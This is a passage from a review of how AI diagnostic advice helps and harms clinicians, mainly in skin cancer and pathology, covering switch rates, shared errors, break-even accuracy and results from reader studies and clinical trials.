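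The effect of unaided confidence was small and borderline significant (p = 0.050). The link with aided confidence was clearer, but it is hard to interpret because readers gave that rating after they had seen the AI's figure and entered their answer. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident while using the AI makes people rely on it more, but answering close to the AI's figure could equally make them more confident. Mean confidence rose from 3.30 unaided to 3.64 with the AI.

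### When the AI repeats the reader's mistake

A reader and an AI can both be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true share is 20%, the reader estimates 35% and the AI then gives 40%. This wouldn't count as a harmful switch, because the reader was already wrong, but the AI's figure may have stopped the reader from doubting the estimate.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect, which they called confirmation bias, in the estimates of the same 28 experts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. Instead of using the 25% cutoff, the researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than 5 percentage points from the reference value.

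They began with 216 wrong aided estimates for which the unaided reader, the AI and the aided reader had all erred in the same direction. The further the AI's figure was from the reader's first estimate, the further the final answer was from the AI's figure. The slope was 0.61, so for every 10 points between the reader and the AI at the start, about 6 remained at the end.

That slope alone does not show confirmation bias. Someone who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's figure, whether or not it agreed with them, would produce the same slope. The researchers recognised this and added a second test, which compared how much weight readers gave to AI figures close to their own and to more distant ones, with the cutoff at 15 points. They included only cases where both the unaided and the aided estimates were wrong.

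| | AI within 15 points of the reader | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on AI figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that readers gave more weight to an AI that confirmed their errors. The weights differ in that direction, but the evidence is weak. The difference is 0.17, and they report no test of it. The standard errors of the two AI weights are 0.17 and 0.06, which gives the difference a standard error of roughly 0.18, larger than the difference itself. The weights in the first column are especially uncertain because, when the AI and the reader give similar figures, it is hard to tell which of them the final answer followed.

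The selection of cases also favours the researchers' conclusion. Suppose the true share is 50%, a reader first estimates 30%, and the AI correctly gives 50%. A reader who accepts the AI's figure is right and drops out of the analysis, while one who moves only to 35% stays in. This makes distant advice look less influential. In the group with close advice, the researchers kept only cases where both the reader's final estimate and the AI's figure were wrong. Readers who rejected the AI's figure and found the right answer would drop out, so a larger share of those remaining would have stayed near the AI's figure.

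The confidence ratings fit false reassurance better. Readers were more confident in their wrong answers when the AI had given a similar figure, and Maron's dermatologists also became surer of wrong diagnoses that the network shared. But the comparison here is between different images. Some images may look easier than they are, so readers feel confident from the start and make the same mistake as the AI. The paper doesn't report the readers' unaided confidence in these two groups, which would help distinguish the explanations.

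The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the slope fell from 0.65 without a time limit to 0.56 with the countdown. They interpret this as a weaker bias, perhaps because hurried readers accept the AI's figure whether or not it matches their own. However, a lower slope means only that readers ended up closer to the AI's figure, which is the same pattern as the rise in reliance under time pressure. The difference of 0.09 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

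The 28 experts never took a second look without the AI, so their results can't establish that it entrenches mistakes. That would require knowing how often readers correct the same mistakes unaided. If, for example, readers corrected 30% of their wrong estimates on a second look without the AI but only 15% after seeing an AI figure with a similar error, the AI would have prevented half of the corrections.

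## How accurate the AI must be before its help outweighs its harm

An AI can be less accurate than a reader and still raise that reader's accuracy, if the reader accepts its correct advice more readily than its wrong advice. How often readers in the studies switched their answers gives a rough idea of how much less accurate the AI can be.

Let $r$ be the reader's unaided accuracy and $a$ the AI's. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the AI is right on a share $(1-r)a$ of the images, and only the reader is right on a share $r(1-a)$. With a helpful switch rate of $h$ and a harmful one of $s$, advice raises accuracy when

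$$(1-r)\,a\,h > r\,(1-a)\,s$$

The same condition is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{a}{1-a} > \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{s}{h}$$

The twelve dermatologists studied by Maron and colleagues made 46% of the possible helpful switches and 39% of the possible harmful ones, so the ratio of the harmful rate to the helpful rate, $s/h$, is about 0.85. A reader who is right 65% of the time has odds of 1.86 to 1 of being right. For the AI's help to outweigh its harm, its odds must then be above 1.57 to 1, which means an accuracy above about 61%.

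| Reader's unaided accuracy | AI accuracy needed at Maron's switch rates (46% and 39%) | AI accuracy needed at Küper's switch rates (10% and 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 61% | 73% |
| 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 95% | 94% | 96% |

Accurate readers need a more accurate AI because they have more correct answers that wrong advice could overturn and fewer mistakes that correct advice could fix. A reader who is right 95% of the time has 19 correct answers for every mistake.

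The break-even point depends on the ratio of the two switch rates, so readers who switched a tenth as often in both directions would need the AI to be just as accurate, but would gain only a tenth as much from it. The dermatologists in Küper's study accepted wrong advice slightly more readily than correct advice, so they needed an AI more accurate than themselves. The study's published counts imply that their unaided accuracy was about 64% and the break-even point was near 72%. The AI was right on 79% of the lesions, and the dermatologists' accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point.

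### Different readers, different switch rates

These thresholds are only illustrations, because switch rates vary and the studies measured them imprecisely. Pairing opposite ends of the confidence intervals for Maron's two rates gives a break-even AI accuracy between 78% and 94% for a reader who is 90% accurate.

The liver cancer study suggests a threshold near the bottom of that range. Its pathologists were right about 90% of the time unaided, and their model was right 84% of the time, below the 88% in the table. They still made slightly more correct diagnoses with the model (804) than without it (790). The earlier estimates of their gains and losses imply that they corrected about three quarters of their mistakes when the model was right, and gave up about 30% of their correct answers when it was wrong. At those rates, the break-even accuracy would be roughly 78%.

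Readers' confidence and the difficulty of the case also affect how often they switch to the AI's answer. Experts in Tschandl's skin study switched more often when they were unsure. Unsure readers may accept more good and bad advice alike, so the benefit depends on whether they can still tell the two apart. An AI can also be accurate enough on average but not on hard cases, as the liver model was not on poorly differentiated tumours.

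In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made their own diagnosis and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. Even within this one experiment, the share of initial mistakes they corrected varied by physician, from 35.4% to 47.2%.

Switch rates can also change as the AI improves. Doctors in Groh's study acted on the same suggestions more often when they came from a stronger classifier. If greater trust raises both switch rates in proportion, the break-even accuracy stays the same. If it makes readers especially less critical of wrong advice, the break-even accuracy rises.

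### When the reader and the AI fail on the same images

The formula so far assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the reader's. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence against this for dermoscopic images. They trained five types of network on a public collection and tested them on images held back from training. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had been random, they would have shared at most about three.

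Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 control images that all five networks had classified correctly. They saw no AI output. Among the images the researchers kept for analysis, the dermatologists' majority diagnosis was right on 45 of 152 difficult images (29.6%) and 49 of 74 control images (66.2%). They recognised 9 of 10 melanomas in the control images but only 31 of 58 in the difficult ones.

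Poor image quality explains some of the shared difficulty, though the researchers left out the difficult images that the dermatologists had flagged as poor. The two groups also contained different mixes of diagnoses, so the exact size of the gap is hard to interpret. Images that five networks all misclassified are an extreme selection, and the errors of Maron's dermatologists overlapped much less with those of the single network in that study.

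The result still matters for judging harm because it shows that readers can do badly on images the AI gets wrong even when they haven't seen its advice.

Shared errors have a smaller effect on the net gain than one might expect. Suppose the reader and the AI are both wrong on an extra share $d$ of the images, beyond what unrelated errors would produce. There are then $d$ fewer images where only the AI is right, but also $d$ fewer where only the reader is right:

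$$\text{net gain} = (1-r)\,a\,h - r\,(1-a)\,s - d\,(h-s)$$

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital that compares its clinicians with a language model on 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71%. At Maron's switch rates, the net gain in accuracy would be 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the errors were unrelated.

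The overlap does more harm when readers are good at judging advice. If they accepted 90% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice, the same extra overlap would take away about 0.6 points. In the extreme case, an AI less accurate than the reader fails on every image the reader gets wrong. It then never leads the reader to switch to a correct answer, and the break-even point rises to the reader's own accuracy.

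Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals reject a model if shared errors exceed the level expected by chance by a set margin, such as 20%. Based on the arithmetic above, this rule would probably do little for average accuracy. A better argument for it is that shared errors are hard to catch, because nothing prompts a second opinion when the reader and the AI give the same answer. Maron's dermatologists also became more confident when the network made the same mistakes they had.

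Readers may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a dermatologist suspects melanoma because of an irregular border, and the AI suggests melanoma because of the same border. The suggestion adds little, but the dermatologist may treat it as an independent opinion. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this for a choice between two equally likely answers. By its formula, if a reader with 90% accuracy already has all the evidence behind a 77%-accurate AI and gives that evidence full weight again, the reader's accuracy drops to just under 89%. With a 61%-accurate AI, it drops only to 89.5%, so a better AI can do slightly more damage.

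Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with chatbots, not to clinicians. The participants gained 21 points from the AI, although they gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap in evidence was too small to show clearly whether they double-counted it.

### A missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy

Accuracy gives the same weight to a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy. Decision curve analysis weights them by the risk at which a doctor would act. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* defines the result, called net benefit, as

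$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a suspicious mole, a true positive is a melanoma that the doctor biopsies, a false positive is a biopsy that finds no melanoma, and $n$ is the number of lesions. The threshold $p$ is the lowest risk of melanoma at which the doctor would biopsy. At a threshold of 5%, $p/(1-p)$ is 1/19, so missing one melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies.

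The right threshold depends on the procedure and the patient. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a threshold below 2% or 3% hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. They think one that low might be reasonable for skin biopsy, which is much safer.

Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, provide real numbers for the formula. Dermatologists at one centre saw an AI's scores for 603 lesions already due for biopsy, 95 of which proved to be melanomas. After seeing the scores, they would have biopsied 91 of the melanomas and 337 of the 508 other lesions. At a 5% threshold, the calculation is:

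| Strategy | True positives / n | False positives / n × 1/19 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy every lesion | 95/603 = 0.1575 | 508/603 × 1/19 = 0.0443 | 0.1132 |
| Follow the decisions made after seeing the AI | 91/603 = 0.1509 | 337/603 × 1/19 = 0.0294 | 0.1215 |

The dermatologists would have avoided 171 needless biopsies but missed 4 melanomas. At this exchange rate, avoiding that many biopsies makes up for missing 9 melanomas, so the net benefit equals finding 5 more melanomas with no extra biopsies. By these counts, the benefit disappears if missing a melanoma is worse than about 43 needless biopsies. Marchetti and colleagues put the limit at about 50.

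This doesn't isolate the AI's effect, because the comparison is with biopsying every lesion, not with the dermatologists' unaided choices. Every lesion in the study was in fact biopsied. The formula also gives every melanoma the same weight, but all four missed melanomas were invasive, and none of the 49 confined to the surface layer was missed. One dermatologist made all four errors. The AI scored three of the four melanomas above its cutoff for suspicion, so false reassurance from the AI is an unlikely explanation.

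Weighting errors by the harm they cause can reverse a conclusion based on accuracy alone. In the invented example of 100 lesions, a reader who gained 8 correct diagnoses of moles and lost 4 of melanomas had a net gain of 4. At a 5% threshold, 8 correct diagnoses of moles count for less than half of one correct diagnosis of melanoma, so the advice did far more harm than good. Researchers can check for this by applying the break-even condition separately to melanomas, using sensitivity, and to moles, using specificity.

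### Can gains for some patients offset harm to others?

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual diagnoses change. Suppose a reader with 90% accuracy diagnoses 1,000 patients with help from an AI whose accuracy is at the break-even point of about 88%. At Maron's switch rates, about 41 patients gain a correct diagnosis and about 41 others lose one.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count decision support as harmful whenever a person who would have been right alone is wrong with it, whatever happens in other cases. They study systems that make an expert choose from a shortlist of answers, which can do harm by leaving out the right one. They show how to keep the expected rate of harm below a chosen limit, but they found a trade-off between avoiding harm and raising accuracy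 in data from two experiments.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, interpret "do no harm" as a reason to give harm more weight than benefit, so that causing the death of a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than failing to save one whom treatment would have saved. If harm and benefit count equally, benefits to some patients can fully make up for harm to others. If a lost correct diagnosis counts twice as much as a gained one, the break-even point for the 90%-accurate reader rises from 88% to 94%.

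Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question that extra weight, since withholding a fatal treatment and giving a life-saving one both save a life. They also point out that doctors often choose between two treatments with equal average results, even though some patients would have done better on the other. Picking either meets the usual standard of care. Under their alternative definition, a choice is harmful if it gives a worse expected outcome for patients with the same known characteristics.

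Sawant and Stensrud (2026) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that counting harmed patients can produce circular rankings. In their invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. This happens because the method counts how many patients do worse but ignores how much worse. The problem doesn't arise if a diagnosis is simply right or wrong, because gains minus losses then equal the change in accuracy. It could arise if researchers ranked errors by severity.

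How accurate the AI must be depends largely on whether anyone can predict which patients its advice will harm. In *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, Nikolic (2026) observes that moral limits on causing harm are strictest when one person suffers for another's benefit. Surgery injures the same patient it is meant to help, with that patient's consent. AI advice helps some patients and harms others, but if nobody can predict which, it may still give each of them a better chance of a correct diagnosis.

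That defence fails when doctors can identify in advance a group likely to do worse, such as patients with a type of tumour that the AI often misclassifies. Showing the AI's advice for those patients would be harmful even by Sarvet and Stensrud's definition, regardless of gains among other patients.

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) calls it unrealistic to demand that a policy harm nobody, and instead proposes maximising the overall benefit while keeping harm below an acceptable level. People may set that level lower for machines. Staff in a Danish radiology department would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans, according to *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023). But a harmful switch is a human error that follows an AI error, so it is unclear which limit should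 apply.

### What a study has to report

Average accuracy with and without AI is not enough for these calculations. Researchers also need to publish:

- how many readings fall into each of the four combinations of reader right or wrong and AI right or wrong, before the reader sees the advice
- how many answers changed in each combination, including those where the reader and the AI agreed
- the same counts for each diagnosis, reader and level of difficulty
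- how many different images the AI got wrong, as well as how many readings
- in a crossover study, how often readers reverse their own answers without AI.

Amoei and colleagues also recommend recording the four combinations. To their knowledge, reporting standards for clinical AI do not require data on shared errors. Measuring this overlap precisely takes a very large sample. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

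*Human-AI Co-reasoning* reports the share of initially wrong diagnoses that each physician corrected and the share of initially correct ones that each abandoned, and defines net benefit as the first minus the second. This figure can mislead without the underlying counts. For example, a physician who starts at 90% accuracy, corrects 40% of the wrong diagnoses and abandons 10% of the correct ones would score +30 points, but out of 100 patients, 4 would gain a correct diagnosis and 9 would lose one.

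## How far the results carry over to clinics

An AI that exceeds the break-even accuracy on a research collection may fall below it in a clinic, where lesions vary more and photographs are often worse. Researchers have recently measured how often classifiers are wrong under those conditions, and a few have observed clinicians using them on real patients.

### Rare lesions and uneven photographs

Anriot and colleagues tested AI and physicians separately on 1,117 cases, deliberately including rare and difficult lesions. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that 652 physicians took part between March 2023 and August 2025. Each case had a dermoscopic image, at least one ordinary photograph, and the patient's details and history. The diagnoses fell into nine categories.

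| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |
| First-generation network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |

PanDerm scored 81% on its own in the 2025 reader study with 41 clinicians, but 72.2% on Anriot's cases, which is about 28 errors per 100 cases instead of 19. The two tests used different categories, and Anriot's cases may be harder than those in an ordinary clinic. Still, the drop suggests that clinicians will see more wrong advice than a score from a curated collection implies.

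If the most experienced physicians switched answers at the same rates as Maron's dermatologists, their break-even accuracy would be about 71%, and PanDerm would barely help them. At the rates in Küper's study, it would be about 80%, and PanDerm's advice would make them less accurate. Physicians in their first year would benefit at either set of rates. These estimates are rough because both sets of rates come from experiments with only two possible answers.

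PanDerm was better than the physicians at separating benign from malignant lesions, with a balanced accuracy of 82% against 65%. Most of that lead came from its specificity of 94%. Its balanced accuracy and specificity imply a sensitivity of about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. The most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity, and McNulty (2026) describes clinicians as accepting more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. The main risk for an expert who deferred to PanDerm would therefore be wrongly accepting that a malignant lesion was benign.

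A high overall score can hide poor detection of cancer. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a test of a consumer app in India whose first three suggestions included the right type of condition 86.1% of the time, but whose sensitivity for malignant tumours was 10%.

### An audit of 1,230 NHS referrals

A clinic can also use an AI that errs in the other direction. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) audited the first three months of use, starting in November 2024, of an AI called DERM at a dermatology department in north-west England. DERM assessed 1,230 lesions that general practitioners had referred as possible skin cancer. The department did not use it for children, patients with four or more lesions, or large or ulcerated lesions.

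A dermatologist remotely reviewed the AI's assessments of 519 lesions, including those it would have discharged and 208 whose images it could not analyse. Patients with the other 711 lesions went straight to a face-to-face appointment, where the dermatologist could see the AI's diagnosis.

The table covers lesions that doctors went on to biopsy. The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages.

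| | AI | Dermatologists in clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recognised | 141 of 148 (95.3%) | 131 of 148 (88.5%) |
| Benign lesions recognised | 43 of 205 (21%) | 125 of 205 (61%) |
| Exact diagnosis correct | 91 of 318 (28.6%) | 196 of 318 (61.6%) |

The AI classified four of the cancers (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas) as benign, but the remote reviewers sent all four patients to the clinic. It labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis. Those patients had appointments anyway, but a department that gives actinic keratoses low priority might have seen them much later. British policy now allows such systems to work without human review, which Earnshaw and colleagues think may be premature.

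The AI's many false alarms are partly by design. If its output gives a lesion a 95% chance of being a mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma, it may still report melanoma, to reduce the risk of missing one. The 21% specificity leaves out harmless lesions that nobody biopsied, so the figure for all referrals would be higher. The 95.3% sensitivity may similarly be too high, because it does not account for any cancers among the 274 lesions that reviewers discharged without a face-to-face appointment.

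The audit has no unaided diagnoses, so harmful switches cannot be counted. The dermatologists clearly did not just copy the AI, though, because the totals imply that they made the exact diagnosis in at least 105 of the 227 lesions where the AI's was wrong. They may have got some of the others wrong because of the AI.

To limit the AI's influence, Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that it report only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". In the 2020 skin study by Tschandl and colleagues, seeing only a malignancy score did not help readers name the lesion. But dermatologists would lose little by giving up a specific AI diagnosis that is right 29% of the time.

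### Which way each difference pushes the results

Reader studies usually contain far more cancers than a clinic sees, which makes an AI's cancer warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. Half the lesions in Maron's study were melanomas, and about 80% of the AI's melanoma suggestions were right. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) includes a clinic where only about 3% of lesions were melanomas. At that rate, about 11% of the melanoma suggestions from an AI with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right. A clinician who accepted them as readily as Maron's dermatologists did would order many needless biopsies. The AI's benign suggestions would be wrong less than 1% of the time, compared with 16% in Maron's study, so false reassurance would affect fewer patients.

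Leaving out patient information probably makes reader studies exaggerate both the gains and the harm from AI, though the effect of patient history alone seems modest. *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer* describes an experiment by Haenssle and colleagues in which dermatologists first saw only dermoscopic images, then also clinical information and ordinary photographs. Their specificity rose from 71.3% to 75.7%. Their sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, but that increase could be due to chance.

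A full examination may give doctors information that photographs don't. Han and colleagues found that their algorithm nearly matched dermatologists who saw only photographs, but did worse than doctors who had examined the patients. A biopsy can correct a false alarm, but it can't reveal a cancer that the doctor has decided not to biopsy.

Clinicians are probably more cautious about advice that a lesion is harmless when a mistake could harm a real patient. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study that asked dermatologists how they would respond to an AI that disagreed with them. If the AI called a lesion malignant when they thought it benign, 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy it. If the AI called a suspicious lesion benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. Reader studies may therefore overstate the number of cancers missed because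 of false reassurance and understate the number of needless biopsies. However, dermatologists may not do what they said they would, and those in Marchetti's study would have cancelled many biopsies after seeing the AI's scores.

Short experiments may understate the benefit of AI, because clinicians need time to learn to use a tool. Kim (2022), in *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, reports that trainees in a Korean trial showed no gain in the accuracy of their first diagnosis over the first 10 cases, but gained up to 22 percentage points in later ones. Short experiments could also miss harm from years of use. Earnshaw and colleagues cite a colonoscopy study on the risk that doctors lose skill after working with AI.

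If a real product makes fewer errors than researchers plant in an experiment, it does less total harm, but clinicians who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them. Each error could then do more harm than in the experiment.

Whether real errors are rarer depends on the task. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a prostate AI on 150 biopsy slides from several Indian institutions. The AI found all 109 cancers and wrongly flagged 3 of 41 benign slides, but it gave the exact grade for only 57 of the cancers. When the grade was wrong, it was more often too high than too low. A pathologist using this tool would rarely see a wrong answer about whether cancer was present, but would see a wrong grade for almost half of the cancers.

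Even the perfect detection score may not carry over to clinics. A true miss rate of up to about 3% could still produce no misses among 109 cancers. The set contained many high-grade tumours and only four of the lowest grade, and the researchers excluded slides too poor for a pathologist to interpret.

Altered outputs like those in the 2020 skin experiment could push the result in either direction.

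### Pooled results on skin cancer

Few researchers test clinicians and AI together. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* examined 93 papers from 2023 on AI for skin cancer diagnosis, and only 3 compared dermatologists with and without the tool.

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found 12 such studies published up to November 2022 and pooled ten of them, including those by Tschandl and Maron.

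| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Non-dermatologists | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

Both measures rose, so clinicians did not find more cancers just by calling more lesions malignant. But only three of the ten pooled studies took place in clinics, and the studies differed widely in their tasks and AI. Krakowski and colleagues did not split the pooled figures by whether the AI was right, so the averages could hide many cases in which clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. They note that clinicians did worse after wrong advice in two of the studies, including Tschandl's.

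Measuring harm is also harder in a clinic, because doctors do not biopsy every lesion. In a Swiss study that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, the reference diagnosis for lesions without a biopsy was the dermatologist's own diagnosis when it agreed with two AI tools. A dermatologist who wrongly accepted the tools' answer would therefore have scored as correct. Krakowski and colleagues avoided this by pooling only the biopsied lesions from that study.

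The prospective evidence on melanoma is even more limited. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found 11 studies that met their criteria, but only one reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with AI. The sensitivity of AI alone ranged from 16.4% to 100%. Nine of the studies included only patients with suspicious, pigmented or mole-like lesions, so the results leave out many of the harmless growths that clinicians see.

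### Trials with real patients

Winkler and colleagues ran the only study of aided dermatologists in that meta-analysis. According to Healio's *Convolutional neural networks increase dermatologists’ diagnostic accuracy of skin cancer* (2023), 22 dermatologists examined 188 patients from head to toe and assessed 228 suspicious lesions (38 melanomas and 190 moles). They then saw the results of a commercially available neural network and could change their decisions.

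| | Dermatologists alone | Network alone | Dermatologists with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.2% | 81.6% | 100% |
| Specificity | 72.1% | 88.9% | 83.7% |

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues give the aided sensitivity as 91.9%, which seems to be a mistake. The 86.4% accuracy they also report is possible only if the dermatologists recognised all 38 melanomas, which is a sensitivity of 100%, and 91.9% is the average of 100% and 83.7%.

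The dermatologists ended with all 38 melanomas correct, including the seven that the network missed, so they made no harmful switches on melanomas. That is encouraging, but they could have made such a switch on at most those seven. The published totals don't show whether they gave up any correct diagnoses of moles. Removals of harmless moles fell by 19.2%. The gain in accuracy came mainly from dermatologists with less than five years of experience, while the accuracy of the others hardly changed (74.1% and 75.9%).

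Kim describes two Korean trials in which doctors in training examined patients with suspicious skin lesions. In the first, they diagnosed 144 patients, then saw the AI's three most likely diagnoses and a malignancy score. They changed their first diagnosis for 41 patients, switching to a correct one for 29 and an incorrect one for 12. Correct diagnoses rose by 17, from 67 to 84, so all 12 incorrect changes must have replaced correct diagnoses.

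The trainees therefore gained about 20 correct diagnoses and lost about 8 per 100 patients. The balance was similar in Maron's reader study, where dermatologists gained about 12 and lost about 4 per 100 images. Kim doesn't report whether the AI's first suggestion was wrong in the 12 cases, and the trainees could also have picked its second or third. By the published percentages, they recognised 18 of 23 malignant lesions before the advice and 17 after it, so the overall gain in correct diagnoses did not come from recognising more cancers.

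This trial also had a comparison group, which Maron's study lacked. For another 141 patients, the trainees looked at the photographs again without AI, and their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.8%. That rise could be due to chance, but it is about half the size of the rise with AI. Final accuracy was 58.3% with AI and 51.8% without it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.27).

The second trial, reported in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022), randomly assigned 576 patients to examination with or without AI. The eight doctors correctly diagnosed 52.5% of patients with AI and 43.4% without it (p = 0.035). Interns, who had almost no training in dermatology, reached 53.3% with AI and 29.7% without it. First-year dermatology residents reached 51.7% with AI and 56.6% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

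The patients in this trial had 83 different conditions, and the AI was bound to be wrong about the 30 that its training had not covered. According to Krakowski and colleagues, this is the other study in which clinicians did worse after wrong advice. The p-value was calculated as if the patients were independent, but only four interns and four residents made all the diagnoses. Within the AI group, doctors' changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 41.4, so a different eight doctors might have produced a different result.

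In pathology, the Dutch study of consecutive prostate cases could not separate harmful switches from corrections.

### Newer models

The developers of PanDerm also tested it on a wider range of skin disease. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 37 readers listed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, with and without the model's help. The photographs covered 128 conditions. With help, the share of lists that included the right condition rose from 54% to 63.4%. Readers without dermatology training changed their diagnoses in 28.6% of cases, compared with 12.9% for those with it, and gained more from the model's help.

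Under this measure, a reader who moves a wrong AI suggestion into first place and the right diagnosis down to second still gets full credit. The developers also scored the first diagnosis alone, from 1 for a serious mismatch to 4 for an exact match. The readers' average rose from 2.83 to 3.08 with PanDerm's help, while PanDerm alone scored 3.6, so the readers closed about a third of the gap.

The main results don't separate cases where PanDerm was right from cases where it was wrong, either for these photographs or for the dermoscopic images in the earlier experiment. Readers' average confidence rose from 2.17 to 2.42 on a four-point scale with PanDerm's help, but these averages don't show whether confidence also rose when PanDerm was wrong.

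Xu and colleagues did make that split in their experiment with explanations from the language model GPT-4V.
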